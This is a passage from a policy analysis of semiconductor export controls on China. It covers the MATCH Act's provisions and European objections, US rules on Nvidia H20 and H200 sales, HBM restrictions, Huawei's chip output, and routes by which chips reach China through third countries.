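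Costs are a larger part of the explanation. By the figures above, American toolmakers depend on China about as much as ASML and Tokyo Electron do, but the United States can weigh a lead in AI against Lam's lost sales, while the Netherlands has no comparable AI industry. Sojun Park's proposal to compensate allies would offset this imbalance, but it could be expensive. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the ASML sales at risk from the bill at up to $9 billion. With a gross margin of roughly half, ASML would lose up to about $4.5 billion a year in gross profit, less whatever it made by selling the machines elsewhere. The United States could afford to cover that, but it is hard to imagine Congress voting to pay it to Europe's most valuable company. Joint research funding or guaranteed orders from factories in the United States seem more realistic.

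The cost to the Netherlands of restricting exports to China has also been falling. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026) and more recently about a fifth (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

The allies also see different threats. As China's neighbour, Japan has good military reasons to fear Chinese progress but is also more exposed to retaliation. Dutch governments have treated China mostly as an economic problem. The Centre for European Reform's *US-China tech rivalry* argues that Europe is now more united and more hawkish about China than ever, which leaves more room for a deal. It also notes that President Trump let Nvidia resume sales of some high-end chips to China, which makes it harder to ask the Dutch for further sacrifices.

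### How the MATCH Act would work

MATCH stands for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. Eleven members of both parties introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026, and its lead sponsor offered a substitute dated 20 April. The two versions, U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) and U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), differ as follows:

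| | As introduced | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies identify the tools and factories | within 60 days | within 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| Applications to export the tools | policy of denial | presumption of denial |
| Servicing at key factories | policy of denial | licence required |
| Tools covered in any case | all immersion DUV machines and several other named types, among others | tools under certain export classification numbers, among others |
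| Expiry | after five years | after five years |

The substitute calls the tools it covers "key chokepoint" equipment. A tool or component qualifies if American law can reach it and if no "country of concern", which includes China and Russia, makes it "in high volume and with capabilities comparable to" those of the market leader's product. ASML's immersion machines would therefore stay controlled if a Chinese company built only five a year, or if it built hundreds of much less capable ones. The original bill based the comparison on conditions at the date of enactment. The substitute dropped that wording and kept the annual review, so a tool could in principle leave the list once Chinese makers catch up. That might happen soon for cleaning tools, but many tools would stay on the list anyway because of their classification numbers.

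American diplomats would have until the deadline to persuade each "allied supplier country" to adopt two kinds of control. The first would cover key chokepoint tools anywhere in China, except in factories that foreign companies already own and run there. The second would cover practically all goods for key factories, meaning those that make advanced chips or belong to certain restricted companies or Chinese toolmakers. Including the toolmakers matters because they still buy many foreign components.

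Allies could use controls and licensing policies that differ from American law, provided they had "the same practical effect". This is a sensible concession to governments that lack an Entity List, but the standard is demanding because American agencies would judge the results as well as the rules. Japan's controls would probably fail it, even for tools on both countries' lists, if Japanese officials still approve most applications. If an ally met the standard but the agencies later decided that it had "materially weakened" its controls, including through the way it handled applications, they would have to reimpose the American controls within 60 days.

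When the deadline passes, the agencies must either certify that every allied supplier has complied or send Congress a list of those that have not. Without the certificate, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to tools from the listed countries. Under the substitute, it can do so by claiming jurisdiction over the machines directly, restricting what foreign companies may do with essential American components, or cancelling licence exemptions that allies now have. BIS must also send the heads of the affected companies "is informed" letters, described earlier, explaining their duties and the penalties.

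The bill's definition of an "applicable item" makes this reach very broad. The definition covers any foreign product with more than zero percent controlled American content, and any product containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip. The 25 percent threshold that kept American law from blocking ASML's EUV sale in 2018 would no longer matter.

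Some provisions protect American companies. The Commerce Department may not grant the extension if it would harm their technology leadership relative to allied competitors. Another clause says that nothing in the bill directs officials to impose unilateral controls that allies do not match in practice. That clause is hard to reconcile with the duty to tighten American controls by the same deadline, and a reluctant administration could try to use it as an excuse for delay.

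The deadline creates a familiar problem, because buyers can stockpile tools before it arrives. At its 2025 pace, China would buy about $20 billion of tools in 150 days and about $41 billion in 300 days, the substitute's maximum. Those totals include many tools that the bill would not cover, but buyers would presumably hurry to order the ones it would cover. Officials must describe what they have done to prevent stockpiling before they grant an extension, but the bill does not require them to take any such steps during the original 150 or 240 days.

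The five-year expiry is harder to assess. It gives allies some assurance that the arrangement is temporary and forces Congress to review the results. China can also see from it how long it might have to hold out. The Commerce Department could probably keep similar rules in force afterwards under its general powers.

### From the House to the defence bill

Congress almost always passes its annual defence authorisation bill, so members attach measures that might not pass alone. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that supporters moved in July 2026 to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the bill, and that Beijing objected at once. The House passed its version on 22 July. Negotiators from the two chambers then worked on a joint text, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December.

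Until that day it was unclear whether the defense authorization bill would include the MATCH Act. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said that the proposal was too broad and might slip to 2027, but the negotiators kept it. According to 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), a Korean newspaper report, the bill gives the Commerce Department 150 days to issue rules and extends American controls to equipment from allies that do not match them. The bill names ASML's immersion DUV machines and some advanced bonding tools, which join chips and memory in one package. The existing Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix appear to be exempt. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that negotiators had softened the equipment controls from the original bill.

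As of 9 December the bill was not law. The House could vote within days, but the Senate also had to pass it and President Trump had to sign it. The Centre for European Reform thought he might veto it.

### The case for compulsion and the case against

The sponsors argue that China is exploiting gaps between the coalition's rules and that American companies are losing sales to foreign competitors. The evidence above partly supports both claims. Some foreign companies sold where American ones could not, and the allies took most of a year to follow the October 2022 controls. Three years of negotiation since then have not produced a common rule on servicing, but a deadline with a penalty might.

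The Dutch objection is mainly about who decides. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and that he would ask the American administration not to enforce it if it passed (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). Appealing to the administration is shrewd because, although the bill orders the Commerce Department to act, the department would still write the rules, judge "practical effect" and decide whom to prosecute.

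Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report based on POLITICO's coverage. Germany has its own interest, because Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf supply ASML. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on controls and not impose them on each other. He also called Europe's controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage", as Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reported. That claim is too strong, because engineers in Shenzhen built their EUV prototype partly from old ASML components. It also does not address the main complaint of the MATCH Act's sponsors, which is about sales that European rules permit.

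Japan has as much to lose, since Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron all sell tools that the bill could cover. Japanese officials have also worried since 2023 about provoking Beijing. China complains that the controls threaten global supply chains. That complaint is self-interested, but Zeiss has said much the same about the MATCH Act.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues, like its chief executive, that limiting sales would only make Chinese competitors develop their own tools faster. But Beijing is already ordering chipmakers to buy Chinese equipment, so those competitors would still have an incentive to develop tools if sales continued. Continued sales would reduce that incentive most in lithography, where Chinese tools are worst.

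In the 1982 pipeline dispute, European governments ordered their companies to defy American controls, and Washington backed down within months. ASML would find defiance much harder. Its light sources come from its subsidiary in California, and the Centre for European Reform expects that companies which did not comply would lose access to American components and intellectual property. A Dutch order to keep selling to China could therefore leave ASML unable to build machines for anyone. But TSMC, Samsung and Intel all depend on those machines, so the United States could not cut ASML off for long without damaging its own supply of AI chips. Each side would harm itself by escalating, which is a reason to expect a bargain. The Centre recommends one, in which Europe rejects the bill's unilateral method and negotiates directly with Washington over China.

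### Would Chinese factories stop without foreign servicing?

Supporters of a servicing ban sometimes suggest that it would bring China's advanced factories to a halt. Two earlier cases give different answers.

The United States put Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker, on the Entity List in October 2018. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and within months the company had reportedly stopped production. But Jinhua was just starting up, so it needed the toolmakers to install and tune new machines. It also lost its Taiwanese technology partner at the same time.

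YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, was already producing in volume when American toolmakers pulled out their staff in October 2022. It cut jobs and slowed its expansion but kept producing. A year later, TechInsights found one of its 232-layer chips, among the most advanced of their kind, in a product on sale. But YMTC could still get help from Japanese and European suppliers, so its survival does not show what would happen if American, Japanese and European suppliers all withdrew together.

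A working factory would more likely decline than stop. Suppose that its lithography machines normally run for 90 percent of the time, that local engineers can manage only 80 percent, and that 8 percent of the machines break down each year in ways nobody in China can repair. Suppose also that engineers can save half of those by taking parts from the dead ones. Output, compared with a fully serviced factory, would then be:

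| Years without foreign servicing | No reuse of parts | Half of the failures saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 85% |
| 3 | 69% | 79% |
| 5 | 59% | 72% |

The true failure rates are unknown and probably differ widely between tools. Output of advanced chips would fall more than the table implies, because SMIC's finest layers need several exposures in nearly perfect alignment. A machine that has drifted slightly can still print car chips but spoils more of the AI processors. In the multi-patterning example in the previous section, raising the loss per extra exposure from 0.5 to 1 percent removes another 14 percent of good chips, even if no machine breaks down.

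A ban would hurt new or expanding factories most, because China has the least experience installing the latest machines. The effect would be smallest on factories that run older tools and have a store of spare parts, and the record purchases of 2023 to 2025 may have included many such parts. The coalition would also lose some information, because engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron learn a good deal about which machines a Chinese factory has and whether they are working, and governments can ask for this information as a condition of a licence. A licensing requirement that officials apply factory by factory, as in the House substitute, could preserve some of that access while denying help to the plants that make AI chips.

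## AI chips and memory: limits on sales to China and China's own output

Export controls limit both the AI chips China can buy and the tools it can use to make its own. Nvidia and AMD design the chips in the United States, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and most of the memory mounted beside them comes from South Korea. The United States can act alone to stop Nvidia from selling to China. To hold back Huawei, which designs China's main substitute for American chips, it also needs Taiwanese and South Korean companies to refuse to supply Huawei with chips and memory.

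### Performance thresholds and redesigned chips

Under the American rule of October 2022, exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it scored at least 4,800 for processing and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The processing score, now called total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The speed of data exchange matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

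The controls applied only to chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia reduced the specification that affected its customers less. It slowed the A100's link to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same to the H100, which has three times the A100's processing score, and called that version the H800.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, so any data-centre chip scoring at least 4,800 needed a licence. To stop companies from selling several small chips in place of one large one, it also set lower limits based on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip scoring at least 2,400 needed a licence if its density was at least 1.6, and one scoring at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was at least 3.2. Nvidia's next model for China, the H20, scored 2,368 and has an area of about 814 square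 millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. It needed no licence under these rules because its score was 1 percent below the 2,400 limit and its density was 9 percent below the 3.2 limit.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 | restricted since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 | allowed until October 2023 |
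| H100 | 15,824 | 3.4 | 900 | restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 3.4 | 400 | allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 | allowed until April 2025, licensed from that summer |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4.8 | 900 | case-by-case review since January 2026 |

The 2023 thresholds were much more effective than those of 2022. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's processing power, which makes it a poor chip for training. But it has faster memory than the H100, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can run a finished model to answer users' requests, which is called inference, because the chip must read the model's parameters again for each new piece of text. The H20 was therefore good at inference just as inference was becoming a large part of demand.

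BIS added limits on memory and link speed in April 2025. Nvidia then designed the RTX 6000D, whose memory moves 1,398 gigabytes a second, just under the new limit of 1,400.

### High-bandwidth memory and South Korea

In December 2024 BIS began to require a licence to sell high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China as a separate component. The rule applied to memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included every type of HBM then in production. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also applied to memory made in South Korea with American tools, so Samsung and SK Hynix had to stop these sales although South Korea had passed no such rule.

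The limits on HBM sales to China cost Samsung the most. SK Hynix was selling most of its HBM to Nvidia, but Samsung had struggled to meet Nvidia's standards, and Reuters reported in August 2024 that about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue came from China. South Korea got nothing explicit in return for the limits. Washington had leverage over both companies, though, because their memory factories in China need American tools. In August 2025 Washington announced that it would end their standing permission to import those tools, and it later issued one-year licences.

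HBM is close to the ideal case for coalition controls, because only three companies make it in quantity and Chinese suppliers had almost none to offer when the control began. But Chinese buyers had expected the control for months and stockpiled HBM before it took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained 13 million stacks from Samsung, enough for 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C processors at eight stacks each. It also reported that some HBM continued to reach China in cheap packages designed to be taken apart. These are one firm's estimates, but even half that stockpile would have supplied Huawei for well over a year.

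The control does not cover HBM inside a finished processor. BIS applies its processor limits to the whole chip. Each Nvidia H200 contains six stacks of HBM. South Korean memory can therefore go to China inside an Nvidia chip, but not to Huawei for use in its Ascend chips.

### Taiwan and the dies that reached Huawei

TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020, when the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found that TSMC had made its processor die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and alerted the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

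CSIS reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million of these dies through intermediaries. This happened because of a failure at one supplier, which did not intend to break the rules. Each 910C combines two dies, and CSIS estimated that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, so 2 million dies could make about 750,000 processors. Each has around four-fifths of an H100's computing power, so the total is equivalent to 600,000 H100s. That is nearly as much as Huawei planned to make in all of 2026.

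The United States responded by making chip factories more responsible for knowing their customers. In November 2024 it sent TSMC an "is informed" letter that stopped shipments of advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. Since January 2025, factories everywhere have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI processor unless its designer is on an approved list or other evidence, such as a transistor count from a trusted packaging company, proves otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that in November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

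Taiwan's own listing of Huawei and SMIC in June 2025 changed little for TSMC, which was already under American jurisdiction. It mattered more for Taiwanese suppliers that use no American technology, such as makers of materials and the contractors that press reports in 2023 had linked to new Chinese chip plants. It also lets Taiwanese prosecutors act even if Washington relaxes its rules. No other state that supplies AI chips and memory has named China's leading chip companies as targets so publicly.

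### The H20: banned, allowed and then unwanted

The Trump administration told Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence. Technology journalist Saleem notes that Nvidia wrote off stock worth billions of dollars. The administration changed course in July and said it would grant licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from the sales.

Officials defended the change as a way to keep Chinese developers using American technology, while the head of the House committee on China demanded an explanation. Neither side had accounted for Beijing's opposition to the sales. In July, Beijing summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible "backdoors" in the H20, and it then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter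 when the ban began.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Moolenaar (2025), who chairs the House committee on China, objected that the United States might supply China with millions of chips "generations beyond its domestic capabilities". Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing in January that the chips would "supercharge" China's military modernisation (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026).

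The rule took effect that month. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, so BIS apparently set the limit to include it. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the exporter must also certify that:

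- the chip was already on sale in the United States, and exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers;
- total shipments of that product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of its shipments to customers in the United States;
- the buyer is not a prohibited military user, has adequate security and will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from each shipment before it leaves.

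Applicants must also list any remote users from China and six other countries, including Russia and Iran. Applications to supply Chinese companies' data centres abroad still face a presumption of denial.

Chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States for the laboratory test, and the government collects a 25 percent import tariff on them. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the tariff lets the government tax the chips before they are re-exported.

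The 50 percent cap is looser than it sounds. It applies to each product separately, and American buyers have mostly moved on to newer chips, so their purchases of the H200 are large but no longer growing much. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, cite an estimate that the cap would allow just under 1 million H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips Tang and Tran expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. The cap mainly protects American customers from shortages. A cap meant to limit China's computing power would more naturally depend on how much computing power China already had.

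The conditions on use are also hard to enforce. Tang and Tran point out that a buyer can move chips after import or hide the real user behind a shell company, and American officials have little ability to inspect a data centre in China.

### Few deliveries despite many licences

From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report on figures released by a House committee. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, which together account for 31 percent of the approved chips, are all on the Pentagon's list of companies it accuses of links to the Chinese military. Most of the approved chips had not been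 shipped, although the former official Chris McGuire described them as already shipped. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments.

Beijing held up H200 sales by requiring its own import approval and granting it sparingly. On the US side, Kessler pressed his staff to speed up export approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could buy limited numbers for training but should prefer Chinese processors for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Earlier reports, cited by Tang and Tran, said approval depended on buying domestic chips as well, in a ratio of 70 to 30.

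The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Beijing required each company to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland. American policy, however, still presumes denial for chips going to Chinese companies' sites abroad. Keeping the chips in Hong Kong satisfies both governments, because American law treats it as part of China while Beijing's import rules treat it as outside the mainland. This may explain the stockpile there. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by November, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The same article reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

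Nvidia's accounts fit the small deliveries better than the large stockpile. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At about $27,000 each, a price Reuters reported in late 2025, those sales would amount to some 90,000 chips, or a tenth of the number approved, while a stockpile of 600,000 would be worth about $16 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpiled chips as sold, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

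Chinese companies wanted more chips than they could get. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. That is about $110,000 per chip, four times the reported export price. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, Nvidia's latest card that complies with the American limits, for over $35 billion. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, reports that Chinese orders for the card exceeded 6 million, while Nvidia could make no more than 3 million for the world in 2027. Nvidia had told partners to expect 5 to 10 percent of what they ordered, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* later put the figure at 1 percent. Chinese companies had shown little interest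 in the similar RTX 6000D a year earlier, when they still hoped for something better.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no plans to resume. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason. Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before. In early December 2026 the Commerce Department was still defending its licences under the January rule, so the United States officially permitted the sales, although Beijing restricted them.

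Control over the policy may also be moving away from BIS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the November rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) reports that in January the committee approved the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress oversight of chip sales to China and write parts of the H200 rule into law.

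### How relaxation affects the allies

The United States licensed H200s in the same months that it was asking Japan and the Netherlands to give up more sales of chipmaking tools. The two positions are compatible, because selling China chips but not the tools to make them keeps customers for Nvidia without helping Huawei's suppliers. An American official could reasonably argue that the H200 decision made tool controls more important. But a Dutch minister would notice that American companies can sell chips to China while ASML loses business, and that the US Treasury takes a quarter of the value of those chip sales.

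The tariff also weakens the security argument for the controls. A government would normally refuse to license a chip it thought dangerous and require no licence for one it thought harmless. Charging for permission suggests the restriction is negotiable, which encourages China to bargain over it and allies to ask for their own exceptions. Washington made a similar mistake in 1981, when it licensed Caterpillar to sell pipelayers to the Soviet Union after asking Japan to stop Komatsu from selling them.

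Taiwan and South Korea would still profit from the relaxation, because TSMC makes the H200 and the 879,000 approved chips would contain more than 5 million stacks of HBM, most of it probably South Korean. Japanese and Dutch toolmakers would gain very little. But South Korea might ask why Samsung cannot sell older memory directly to Chinese companies that are allowed to buy newer memory inside an H200.

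The H20 and H200 decisions have so far made future cooperation with allies harder, but there is no public sign that any ally has loosened its own controls since. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, attributes the 2023 agreement on chipmaking tools to persistent diplomacy, a clear security case and goodwill from cooperation over Russia. Since the H200 decision, the security case has been harder to make, and Washington has turned to threats such as the MATCH Act. The reversal on chip sales probably did not cause Dutch opposition to that bill, which has its own commercial and legal grounds, but it gave opponents a good argument.

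### What Chinese companies can make

Huawei is by far the largest Chinese maker of AI chips. Its main AI chip in 2025 was the 910C, followed by the 950 series in 2026. The ratings below are for 8-bit operations, which are commonly used to run models and increasingly to train them. They come from the companies' specifications and some analysts' estimates.

| Chip | 8-bit operations (trillions a second) | Relative to B300 | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Relative to B300 |
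|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | about 4,500 | 100% | 8.0 | 100% |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 44% | 4.8 | 60% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,600 | 36% | 3.2 | 40% |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 22% | 4.0 | 50% |

Huawei's newer chip has less computing power than the older 910C, which joins two processors, but it has faster memory and handles low-precision formats that the 910C lacks. Neither matches Nvidia's H200, released in 2024. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of the 910C chips and has about 1.7 times the rated computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system of the same period. SemiAnalysis estimated that CloudMatrix uses about four times as much electricity, which China can supply more easily than better chips. Nvidia's software is also more mature, so Chinese developers using Huawei's chips probably get less useful work from each unit of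 rated computing power.

Huawei's chip output is disputed. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 chips that year. Bloomberg reported that September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. These figures differ partly because Kessler was estimating production capacity, while Huawei's plans included dies it already had in stock, some from TSMC.

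Fabrication is one limit on these plans, because SMIC makes the dies without EUV machines and loses many of them to defects. By late 2026 memory seemed to be the tighter limit. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), as HBM prices rose. Huawei's Beijing rival Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent. In December, according to Peddie's *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (2026), Huawei told prospective buyers of its next processor, the 960DT, to find their own HBM. This suggests that Huawei had little HBM to spare.

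China is late in producing its own HBM. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT, the country's leading DRAM maker, has begun to produce small quantities of HBM3E, the type used in the H200. According to Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, the company planned to start regular production by the end of 2026, although only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. At those yields, CXMT must process between 2.3 and 3.5 times as much silicon as SK Hynix for each working chip. SemiAnalysis had expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November.

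Huawei sells processors with its own brand of HBM but has not said who makes the memory. Its researchers are due to present a new memory design in February 2027 with a connection 4,096 bits wide, twice that of HBM4, the latest standard. A wider connection could make up for slower memory. But the design stacks whole wafers, so a fault in any layer can spoil a finished stack. A conference paper is also little evidence of whether a factory can make the design cheaply.

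### Converting chips into compute

Chip counts are misleading because one B300 does as much arithmetic as nearly three 910Cs. A 910C counts as 0.8 H100-equivalents. If Huawei used all 1.6 million planned dies in 910Cs in 2026, at two dies each, it would make 800,000 processors, or 640,000 H100-equivalents. Cambricon reportedly planned 500,000 chips for the year, which would add 150,000 H100-equivalents at perhaps 0.3 each.

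In the chip sales data described earlier, five designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and American designers accounted for 97 percent of that. Even without growth, they would ship about 17.5 million in 2026.

| Supply | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of American output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2025, Kessler's maximum | 200,000 | 160,000 | 0.9% |
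| Huawei, 2025, half of the 2026 plan for the 910C | 300,000 | 240,000 | 1.4% |
| Huawei, 2026, all planned dies | 800,000 | 640,000 | 3.7% |
| Cambricon, 2026, plan | 500,000 | 150,000 | 0.9% |
| Chips licensed for China by May 2026 | 879,000 | about 880,000 | 5.0% |
| Licensed chips probably sold, August to October 2026 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 0.5% |

The 2025 figures may be too low. Huawei's 3 percent share of sales in late 2025 equals 135,000 H100-equivalents in one quarter, more than half the higher estimate for the whole year. The 2026 figures are more likely too high, because they are plans that Huawei seems to have missed, given the shortage of HBM. The American total is probably too low, since Nvidia's output was still growing. Epoch AI forecast that Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, which is consistent with the table.

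China's own factories would supply at most 4 or 5 percent as much new computing power as American designers sell worldwide. The licensed chips alone would have doubled China's supply. Beijing's import limits therefore kept more computing power out of China in 2026 than any American decision that year, though only because Washington had first offered to sell it. These figures exclude smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the next section covers.

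### Whether the controls sped up substitution

Jensen Huang mainly argued that the controls would create a competitor. Chinese developers who cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead and adapt their software to its chips, which Huawei may later sell elsewhere. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

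There is good evidence that the controls pushed Chinese companies toward domestic technology. Huawei introduced its Ascend processors in 2018, but China's internet companies kept buying mostly from Nvidia, because changing software is expensive and Nvidia's chips were better. They began to switch on a large scale only after the controls. Revenue at Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, rose from 65 million yuan in the first half of 2024 to 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025. The study of earnings calls by Clayton and colleagues, described earlier, found that Chinese firms responded to the controls with more research at home.

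Defenders of the controls reply that China would have replaced American chips anyway. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an official goal in 2015, years before any general restriction on AI chips. Defenders also point out that when Washington eased the controls, Beijing turned away the H20 in 2025 and rationed the H200 in 2026, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. Tang and Tran conclude that the sales policy "does not appear to be altering China's push" to build its own AI industry. They expect China to use H200s only until domestic output grows.

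This evidence is limited because it dates from after the controls began. Chinese companies had lost access to the A100, the H800 and the H20 in turn, so Beijing had good reason to distrust an offer of H200s, even if it would have allowed imports had the United States never restricted sales. Its refusals show that relaxing the controls now will not restore the old dependence, but the controls may still have helped end it. Tang and Tran themselves note that each new monitoring requirement gives China another reason to prefer its own chips.

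Chinese companies would still buy American chips if they could, as orders for 6 million RTX Pro 5500s show. The Chinese state had wanted self-sufficiency for years, but before 2022 it had not forced large internet companies to give up Nvidia. The export controls did much to force that change, and since 2025 the state's own import limits have added to the pressure. On this evidence, the controls clearly sped up the adoption of Chinese chips.

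The chip controls' effect on Huawei's production is less clear. Extra demand increases a manufacturer's output only if it has the capacity to make more, and Huawei's rising prices suggest that it could already sell everything it made. It is short of memory and working dies, which the coalition's other controls restrict. In the short run, a ban on H200s therefore raises Huawei's prices and profits much more than its output. Over several years, those profits pay for research and new factories, so the effect on output grows. It will grow faster if CXMT solves its yield problems, because Huawei could then make many more processors to meet the demand that the chip controls have created.

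## Third countries: smuggling, overseas data centres and rented computing

Malaysia makes no advanced AI chips or lithography machines, but its data centres hold thousands of Nvidia processors that Chinese companies use. A state in this position can restrict China's access only by stopping chips from passing through its territory or by limiting who uses them there. The coalition therefore depends on governments that earn money from data centres and have little stake in whether China gets AI.

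### Three routes and the law on each

A Chinese company that cannot legally import an American chip can pay a smuggler to bring it into China, buy it through a subsidiary abroad, or rent time on one that someone else owns. American law closed these routes at different times.

| Route | Where the chips are | What American law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | China | a licence to ship the chips to China, since October 2022 |
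| Buying through a subsidiary | a third country | a licence if the ultimate parent is in China, since November 2023 |
| Renting | a third country or the United States | no licence until November 2026, and since then a licence for large volumes in overseas data centres |

Smuggling usually starts with a seemingly lawful sale to a buyer in a country such as Malaysia or Singapore. The crime under American law is falsely stating where the chips are going, or shipping them onward without a licence.

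The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) targeted subsidiaries separately by making the controls depend on where a buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are located. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, discussed below, merged the part of this control covering the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS said that May that it would not enforce the new requirement, it nearly removed the control on subsidiaries by accident, and exporters began to ask whether Chinese subsidiaries abroad could now buy freely.

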